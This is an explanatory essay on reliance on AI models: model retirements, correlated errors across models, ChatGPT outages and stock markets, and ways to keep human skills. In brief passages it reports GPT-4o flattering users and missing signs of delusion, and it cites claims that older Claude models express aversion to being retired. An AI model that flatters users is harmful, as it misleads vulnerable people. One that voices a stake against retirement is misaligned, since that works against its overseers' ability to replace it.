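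Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a customer's own examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every version fine-tuned from it, though customers may still have their examples. In Kim's data, developers who had to replace a fine-tuned model typically added almost 700 lines of code, compared with six for programs that relied on prompts alone. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training there after 6 January 2027. Eight days later, it will shut down GPT-4o and every version built on it.

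Memory carries over better if the user stays with the same service. OpenAI kept people's GPT-4o conversations and set newer models to continue them, but a user who moves to a competitor may have to leave the record behind. Even on the same service, a new model may respond differently to the same notes, as the protest posts show.

The user's sense of where the model goes wrong is the least visible loss. The purchasing analyst has to discover the successor's weak spots, as she would after an update that changed where the model makes mistakes, but this time she can't go back to the old version.

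With notice, she can start learning the new model's weaknesses before the old one is retired. In the earlier example, she needed about 300 tasks to do this for a new version. At ten briefs a working day, she could complete about 430 in Anthropic's 60 days, which is enough if she starts within the first two weeks or so. In the 15 days that ChatGPT's users had, she could complete only about 110. Either way, she would have to try the new model while the old one still works, which most developers in Kim's study seem not to have done.

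### Do providers owe continued access?

Wu argues that providers decide what happens to a model while users bear the effects, and that individuals and small firms, unlike large companies, can't protect themselves by contract. Lai thinks a company that cultivates a companion-like persona takes on duties when it withdraws that persona, such as offering an archive or optional access to the old model. A programmer can keep using downloaded software after its maker abandons it, but nobody outside OpenAI can keep GPT-4o running.

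The protesters wanted more than the model back. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% asked for access, 12% asked for a fairer transition, and about 1% asked for compensation or some other redress.

The main reason providers give for retiring models is cost. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A company that released four models a year and kept each for 18 months would run six at a time. If it kept them all, it would be running 40 after ten years, many of them for very few people, and that computing power would not be available for newer models.

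This is a good argument against keeping every model available to everyone, but it allows for exceptions. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it in January 2026, partly because researchers find it interesting and many users love it. Such exceptions favour large customers and famous models, so they wouldn't help an analyst who has one subscription and relies on an unremarkable old model.

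There was also a safety objection to keeping GPT-4o. OpenAI had rolled back one flattering version in April 2025, and that August it admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If a model harms some people by agreeing with them, their attachment to it is poor evidence that keeping it would be good for them. Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

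But the people most at risk from such a model may also be badly hurt by its sudden removal. Willison quotes Casey Fiesler, a professor, making this point about users who relied on GPT-4o for advice about their lives. In January 2026, OpenAI gave low use and better successors, not safety, as its reasons for retiring the model. It kept selling GPT-4o through the API for most of another year. Developers using the API can add their own safeguards, but they can also build a companion app without any. The safety concerns are therefore a reason to phase the model out carefully rather than offer it indefinitely as an everyday companion.

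A duty to give adequate notice is easier to defend than a duty to provide permanent access, because its cost is limited and people who depend on a model for their work get time to test a replacement. Altman had also promised plenty of notice, and 15 days does not seem like plenty. Notice is much less helpful to someone who thinks no replacement is possible.

Some critics object to retirement for the sake of the models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that many older Claude models express aversion to being retired and that ignoring this is disrespectful. If so, that could be a reason to keep a model running even if no user missed it. Anthropic lists risks to model welfare among the drawbacks of retirement, along with the loss to researchers who need old models for comparison.

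Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Former users can't use the stored models for now, but preserving the weights makes the loss reversible. Anthropic tells users who miss a model that its practical tips can only partly recreate the experience, and advises them to remember that it has usually deprecated models about a year after release.

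Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, describes a proposal that one of them posted on 7 October 2026. Under the proposal, OpenAI would release the trained model without the training data or methods. OpenAI would not have to pay to run it, and anyone with suitable hardware could keep an unchanging copy.

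Publishing a retired model's weights would not restore everything that people had in ChatGPT, because the memory feature and hidden instructions are part of the service. It would also be permanent, since OpenAI could not withdraw weights that thousands of people had downloaded. The company could withdraw the flattering update of April 2025 within days because it controlled every copy.

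## When many people and institutions share one model

OpenAI's central control over its model let it withdraw the flattering update quickly, but had also let the fault reach all its users at once. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where one pest can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

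Suppose 100 purchasing departments each have to judge whether a large supplier is sound, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, five departments get it wrong on average, and the chance that 20 or more do is about one in ten million. Now suppose all 100 rely on one model that also has a 5% error rate and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still five mistakes, but now there is a one in 20 chance that all 100 departments are wrong together.

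If the supplier collapses, five firms can probably buy from its competitors, but a hundred firms trying to do so in the same week may find nothing left to buy. Monoculture is therefore most harmful where simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones. By contrast, a model that misspells a name in a hundred unrelated files does about as much damage as a hundred clerks who each misspell one.

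### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do damage even in normal conditions, whereas the farming comparison suggests it is harmless until something unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

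If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's next choice. If that firm used its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion and might find a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked fifth. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After filling the first, the committee may do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to hire its original runner-up.

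These invented figures show why both firms might still choose the algorithm. Each cell gives the average value of a hire to the firm.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 100 | 97 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 104 | 98 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't use it, the firm gets 104 instead of 100, and if the rival does, the firm gets 98 instead of 97. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 98, although they would both have got 100 without it. Part of each firm's gain comes from more often hiring good candidates whom the other would have found. If only one firm then gave up the algorithm, it would fall to 97.

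Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

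Some standard models of ranking always meet these conditions, and others only in certain cases. In one, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms together did about 4% worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The theorem shows that a group's decisions can get worse when each member sensibly adopts the same algorithm, but not that they usually do.

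### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models would restore some independence if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

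Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who sit the same exam also choose them. A mistake in the answer key can also make two correct models appear to share an error. The percentages therefore show that models' mistakes are far from random, but not that models are more alike than people.

More recent models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models from Google.

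*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that errors by older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of that gap probably comes from how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). When something unexpected happens, all forecasters who thought it unlikely are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule this out.

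Asking the same model again does not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's typical error, so averaging them would remove the variation but leave the error. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions were given less weight. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

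A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

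Not every comparison shows such similarity. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the average correlation among a group of other models was 0.90. Similarity depends on the models and the task, so a buyer can't assume that two models are independent because different companies made them, or nearly identical because both are good.

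### What ten advisers are worth

A formula from statistics turns these correlations into something easier to interpret. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a supplier's losses and the purchasing analyst averages their answers. If each adviser's error has variance *V* (a measure of spread) and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of the averaged estimate is:

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

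With independent advisers it would be *V/n*. The correlated advisers are therefore worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten advisers with r = 0.6, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more advisers hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

| Average correlation | 2 advisers | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
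| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the advisers' errors have the same variance, that the analyst weights their answers equally, and that the advisers share no bias. If they all underestimate losses by 10%, averaging their answers will not remove that bias, even if their other errors are uncorrelated.

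Hossain and colleagues warn that the result describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority vote is right. In their data, a group of 11 strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were worth only 1.4. Yet the three models' majority vote was right more often (93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the group of 11), because the weak models made many more mistakes.

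A second model protects the analyst better against an outage than against a shared error. Suppose each of two services is unavailable 5% of the time and their outages are unrelated. Both are then down only 0.25% of the time, a twentieth as often as either alone, although overlaps like the one in September 2026 could raise that figure. Now suppose each model answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors correlate at 0.6. The share of questions that both get wrong is:

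0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031, or 3.1%

The second model repeats 62% of the first one's mistakes, so comparing their answers can reveal only the other 38%. The analyst will notice an outage at once, but when both models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation.

Improving the models doesn't necessarily solve this. However many advisers the analyst averages, the variance of the average's error can't fall below *r × V*, where *V* is the variance of each adviser's error and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tests AI agents in financial markets, points out that greater capability may reduce *V* while raising *r*. If *V* falls from 1 to 0.75 but *r* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the lower limit rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so the average of a large group becomes less accurate even though each adviser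 is more accurate.

### Stock markets while ChatGPT was down

Stock markets are a good place to look for the effects of a shared source, because many people judge the same companies at once and exchanges record their trades. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, treated ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found that trading volume fell significantly during them. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, they used eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%.

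Trading volume did not clearly drop until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news, and larger among institutions than among individual investors. Share prices also varied less during outages, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

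A later study by Xiaoxue He (2026), *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, interprets the calmer market differently. It uses 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024, totaling about 35 hours. For each of 2,340 American stocks, it compares five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. This controls for lasting differences between companies and usual patterns within the trading day. A placebo test that dated each outage one day earlier found no significant drop in retail trading.

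During the real outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, and investors' opinions about individual stocks appeared to diverge more. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in the market explained 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Overall volatility fell by about 9%. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%, and market-wide volatility by 27.5%.

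The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many investors similar readings of the news. One investor's unwise purchase tends to offset another's unwise sale when their mistakes are unrelated, but shared mistakes push prices in the same direction. An investor can't avoid the resulting risk by holding many different stocks. If this is right, an outage would disrupt individual investors' work but calm the market as a whole, and the model's availability would carry a risk even when the service works as intended.

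The evidence for this is indirect. The study had no data on what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which traders used it. It uses unusual trading volume as a proxy for disagreement because it has no direct record of investors' opinions. Prices later reverse after retail investors sell while ChatGPT is available, which suggests that these investors overreact, but most of the estimates linking this to ChatGPT are only borderline significant. Some investors may have switched to other models during outages, which would make the effects look smaller than they are. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover how investors behave with today's models and agents.

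Other studies address some of these gaps but don't settle the question. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades began to follow AI-derived sentiment soon after ChatGPT's launch, and that this alignment fell away during outages. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of investors' actual interactions with an AI platform. It associates use of the platform with better-informed trading but also with lower liquidity, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. Xiaoxue He also cites a contrary result from Even-Tov and colleagues' study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Without ChatGPT, Italian investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile.

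### What financial authorities say

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, is concerned about both reliance on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour. In its October 2025 announcement, the FSB (2025) pointed to vulnerabilities in how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its supply is and how easily a user could replace it, and described authorities' monitoring as still at an early stage. In the accompanying report, the FSB explains that supplier dependence and market correlations are particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems are opaque and keep changing.

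In August 2026, the FSB (2026) released a letter that Andrew Bailey, who chairs it, had sent to the G20's central bank governors and finance ministers. Bailey wrote mainly about the risk that advanced AI models pose to cybersecurity, but he also called for resilience among critical technology suppliers and "other common service providers, on which the financial system depends" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). According to Xiaoxue He, institutions including the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements have warned of herding caused by AI.

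These warnings are about what could happen, and the authorities do not yet have the data to say how large the risk is. The two concerns need different responses. If every bank could switch to another provider, one company's outage would do less damage, but banks might still make the same bad trades if the providers' models had similar faults. Cheng, one of the researchers behind the 2023 outage study, told Lee that the fear that one tool's outage would shut down the market is "unwarranted", since large institutions use several. But he warned that all these tools can mislead people, and that if most of the market followed one of them, there would be "only one voice in the market".

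### Why sharing may still be better

A common source can reduce the total number of mistakes if it is accurate enough. If the model shared by the 100 purchasing departments has a 2% error rate, and each department working alone still has a 5% error rate, sharing reduces the average number of mistakes from five to two, although one time in 50 all 100 departments are wrong together. Sharing is worse only if failing together makes each mistake more than 2.5 times as harmful, because 2 × 2.5 = 5. That seems possible for mistakes about a supplier that everyone needs, but unlikely for most office work.

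*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues more broadly that people have exaggerated the dangers. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. The paper points out that such models compare a shared algorithm with evaluators who make independent errors, whereas real people's errors are correlated. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. The more people's errors already correlate, the less independence is lost when they switch to a shared algorithm.

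Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one shared algorithm could combine the information from many separate ones. In their simulations, each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate's quality. Firms hired the best candidates when they all used the average of these estimates, slightly worse ones when each used its own, and clearly worse ones when they all relied on a single estimate. But someone would first have to collect the separate information, which they admit may not be practical. Averaging would also help much less if the estimates shared errors, as those of language models often do.

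Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and language models. Firms did best when each used one of the latest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection. Accuracy mattered more than diversity in this case. But firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Competition may limit the damage too. If every rival uses the same algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm has underrated. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that when firms can choose their methods freely, they reach an outcome at least half as good as the best possible one. A possible loss of half is hardly reassuring, but they expect the loss to be much smaller in normal cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it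 models.

The balance may also change as more people adopt the same tool. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models a stock market in which AI gives investors better information but makes their errors more alike. Prices in the model become more accurate as the first investors adopt AI, then less accurate once too many have. In the paper's data, the gains for companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked about ten and a half months after its launch. Many other things changed over that period, so the timing is only weak evidence that too many investors were using AI by then.

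Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm may stop people from trying unfamiliar options. If a recruitment site ranks someone low, few recruiters look at that person, so the site gets little evidence that could correct the ranking. The same could happen to a new supplier if all 100 departments follow the same model's advice. If the model wrongly advises against the supplier, no department will place an order and discover that it is reliable, as one might if each department decided separately.

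## Practices that reduce the damage

Each failure described so far needs its own remedy. If the purchasing analyst reads accounts without help one day a month, she will cope better with an outage, but she won't notice any sooner that an update has changed how her model processes footnotes. In the earlier notation, unaided practice supports U (her output alone), a tested substitute raises S, and checks on each new version protect A (her output with the model).

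| Failure | Practice | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts wrong advice | Form a view before asking | Experiments with AI |
| Skill fades | Work unaided at set intervals | Aviation, medicine and studies of motor skills |
| Two sources share an error | Consult a source that errs differently | Measurements of AI errors, but not of the habit itself |
| Prompts and history vanish with the service | Keep copies elsewhere | Reasoning from past retirements |
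| An update moves the errors | Run an acceptance test | Software engineering |
| Access stops | Test a substitute and rehearse an outage | Hospitals and finance |
| The provider retires the model | Negotiate notice | Records of software migrations |

### Forming a view before asking

The analyst can write down her recommendation and her main reason before she asks the model, then compare the two answers. If they differ, she has a specific disagreement to resolve, which she would not have had if she had started from the model's draft. Designers can also build this habit into software, using what they call cognitive forcing functions. Doctors used these before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a hasty judgement.

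Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

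These are the results for picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs did about equally well. They recovered a little under half of the correct answers lost to bad advice, so people still did much better on these questions without any AI.

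The forcing designs made no difference to accuracy over all the questions. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Thinking first made people more willing to reject advice, including some good advice. That tradeoff makes sense for a three-year contract, where accepting a bad recommendation does far more harm than hesitating over a good one.

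Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a firm that lets staff vote on the interface may choose the one that protects them least from wrong advice. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the forcing designs raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

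Newer tests have had mixed results. In an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In five studies it also cites, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A page number the analyst can look up in a minute is therefore more useful to her than three paragraphs of the model's reasoning.

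The question people are asked to consider also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and added no mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither. The analyst could ask what a brief takes for granted, such as a parent company's willingness to keep guaranteeing the supplier's debts.

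Thinking before using AI also takes time, and it can backfire when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about industrial pollution in a town and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, throughout, for the last third, or not at all. The table shows their average essay scores.

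| | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the AI at the end did worst, significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal as a whole is statistically significant, although none of the differences between pairs of groups at 30 minutes is.

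Two other results favour starting without the AI when there is time. In the 30-minute sessions, people who had the AI throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it (2.03 points against 2.99). Those who got the AI in the last third made as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. They seem to have formed a view and then used the model to find what they had missed.

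These experiments measured how well people worked on the day, so they provide evidence about A but little about U. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to measuring U. Learners received feedback that made them consider how much of their thinking they were handing over to the AI. They asked it for fewer answers, and on a later test without AI they did about as well as people who had never had it. The feedback helped learners avoid a loss but brought no gain, as with the tutor version of GPT-4 in the Turkish school trial.

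Spending three minutes writing down her view before each of ten daily briefs would take the analyst half an hour. She would do better to do this only for recommendations that commit the firm to something, and go straight to the model when a brief is due in ten minutes.

### Working unaided at set intervals

How often someone should work without the model depends on how quickly the skill fades. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Someone returning to an old task might therefore work at nearly their old pace but make more mistakes.

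Reading accounts is almost entirely a cognitive skill, so it may fade sooner than a physical one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an earlier review in which cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones. But studies of decay often test people who have only just learned a skill, and a skill built over 20 years may last longer.

Medical skills fade at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The evidence is also inconsistent. One review found that health workers never completely lost a skill during gaps in practice of up to two years, but another reported that trainee surgeons had completely lost a shoulder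 procedure after six months. No single practice interval will suit every office task either.

Short, repeated sessions seem to work better than a single long one. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found this pattern across studies of resuscitation training, though many of the studies were short or at risk of bias. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, nursing students improved faster with sessions closer together, but the study did not measure how long the improvement lasted, and daily sessions would be expensive for a hospital. For the analyst, one unaided file a week is probably better than a refresher week every January.

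Airlines have the most experience of maintaining skills that machines normally make unnecessary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is used for 90% of flight time, according to the audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including occasional whole departures and arrivals. The captain decides when it is safe, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

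The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and warns that pilots know the standard test exercises so well that good performance may not reveal their true skill. It recommends that airlines also test pilots in unexpected situations, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without the displays and automatic thrust that normally help. The FAA also wants airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence.

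The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It also asks airlines to use flight data to monitor whether this practice makes flying less precise. Practice on real work is riskier than practice in a simulator because mistakes can affect customers or passengers. An analyst should practise on an old file, or have someone check the result if the contract is live.

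The evidence that practice helps pilots keep their manual flying skills is reasonable but indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra practice would help those who fly less. Gan and Gan also note that government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA could not easily tell how often pilots flew by hand. A firm that recommends working without AI should at least record whether its employees do so.

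Some people who work with AI have devised their own ways to keep practicing. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of cancer radiotherapy staff, one clinician described making at least one treatment plan a week without the AI planning tool, as a way of "sharpening the blade". A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the tool's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet takes little effort and makes the whole team think before seeing the tool's answer. When one person argued for manual practice time, a colleague replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The interviews don't show whether either habit preserved anyone's skill.

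*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a simulation of such schedules. In it, requiring people to work without AI one day in ten left them with 37% more capability than the baseline, and one day in five left them with 92% more. These results depend on assumptions about how people learn and forget, so they are not the scientific evidence that the FAA wants before anyone sets a quota.

An office can pick one recent file each week, at random so that people don't choose easy ones, complete it without the model, and compare the result with the model's. The exercise should include deciding what to look at next, since the airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept their handling skills but struggled to keep track of the flight. Rao, who writes ten briefs in an eight-hour day with the model and four without it, would take two hours over the file instead of 48 minutes, adding 72 minutes,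 or 3%, to a 40-hour week.

### A second source, and notes kept elsewhere

To catch a mistake that she and the model would both make, the analyst needs a source that makes different mistakes. Practice won't help with this, and a second model may not either, for the reason shown by the earlier formula for correlated advisers. The supplier's original filings, a credit agency's report or a call to one of the supplier's customers is more likely to reveal something new. A colleague's opinion is too, provided the colleague sees the accounts and the question but not the model's answer.

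Old files can be used to check whether a second source is worth the extra time. Suppose the model was wrong on 20 of 200 old files and a colleague working alone was wrong on 30. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 20 × 30 / 200 = 3 files, and the colleague's opinion would flag 17 of the model's 20 errors. If both were wrong on 12, it would flag only eight, though the colleague would spend just as long on each file. No experiment described here has followed people who adopted this habit, so the case for it rests on measured correlations and arithmetic.

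Keeping prompts and notes outside the service preserves them if the analyst loses access to it. She can use a plain document to store the prompts that work, two or three examples of good briefs, her saved instructions, and a list of mistakes the model tends to make. She can also export her conversations every month if the service allows it. This takes a few minutes a week, but any extra copies of a supplier's confidential figures also need to be protected.

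The prompts may need rewriting for another model. The part of the file likely to stay useful longest is a line or two on each supplier, in her own words, about why the firm renewed or refused. With those notes, she won't have to reassess every supplier from scratch if she loses the model or stops trusting it. Lackey saw having to start over as the danger of relying on a single authority.

### What cannot wait, and how well people must do it alone

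An organisation can start by listing its tasks and how long each can wait. In a hospital's purchasing department, an oxygen delivery needs approval today and a contract that expires on Friday needs it this week, but the yearly review of stationery suppliers can wait a month. Making the list takes an afternoon and needs no technology. Without it, people will probably start with whatever is at the top of the pile when the AI system goes down.

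Each urgent task then needs a minimum standard for unaided work. Gan and Gan explain how to set one for checking. The organisation names the error that staff must catch, works out what information they would still have without the usual automated checker, and decides what share of errors they must find. It then plants known errors in verified files and has staff check them without the automated checker.

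The test has to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejected every file would find every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology that combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound files wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who finds half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound files scores 1.64. One who finds 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 20% of sound files scores 1.68. The second reviewer looks much better if we count only the errors found, but is barely better at telling good files from bad and is mostly just more willing to flag files. A reviewer would need a score of 2.93 to find 90% of errors while flagging only 5% of sound files.

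During an outage, a firm can also take the inexpensive step of telling staff to flag anything doubtful and accept more false alarms. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the share of errors found from 21.5% to 50.6% with no change in skill. More files without errors would then wait for a second check. The delay would be acceptable for files about stationery but not for those about oxygen.

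A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound files measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 1.64 from 2.93, but not to detect a small decline from one quarter to the next. At ten minutes a file, the test takes 33 hours of staff time, though a department can divide the files among its members if it only needs to know how the group performs. The test also gives staff unaided practice.

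Some managers may plan to retrain people once the model has gone. Gan and Gan point out that training can't protect decisions made before it takes effect. In their example, staff lose 10% of their ability each period, and new training first helps four periods after the interruption begins. To stay above the minimum until then, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

times the required ability. Staff who began exactly at the minimum would be down to 73% of it by the last period before help arrived. The reserve can be smaller if doing the work by hand during the interruption keeps the skill up, or if qualified people can come from elsewhere.

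A firm may let its reserve of human skill run down even if it plans carefully. Gan and Gan simulated firms that bore the full cost of missed errors and chose how much practice to pay for. With a mediocre automated checker, the firm caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With an excellent checker, the firm caught 99.3% while it worked and 21.5% when it first failed. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors human skill catches on a normal day, so the firm stops paying for practice. The figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but this incentive is why a minimum standard for staff skill has to be a separate rule. Requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption added about 15% to the simulated costs of the firm with the excellent checker and nothing to those of the firm with the mediocre one.

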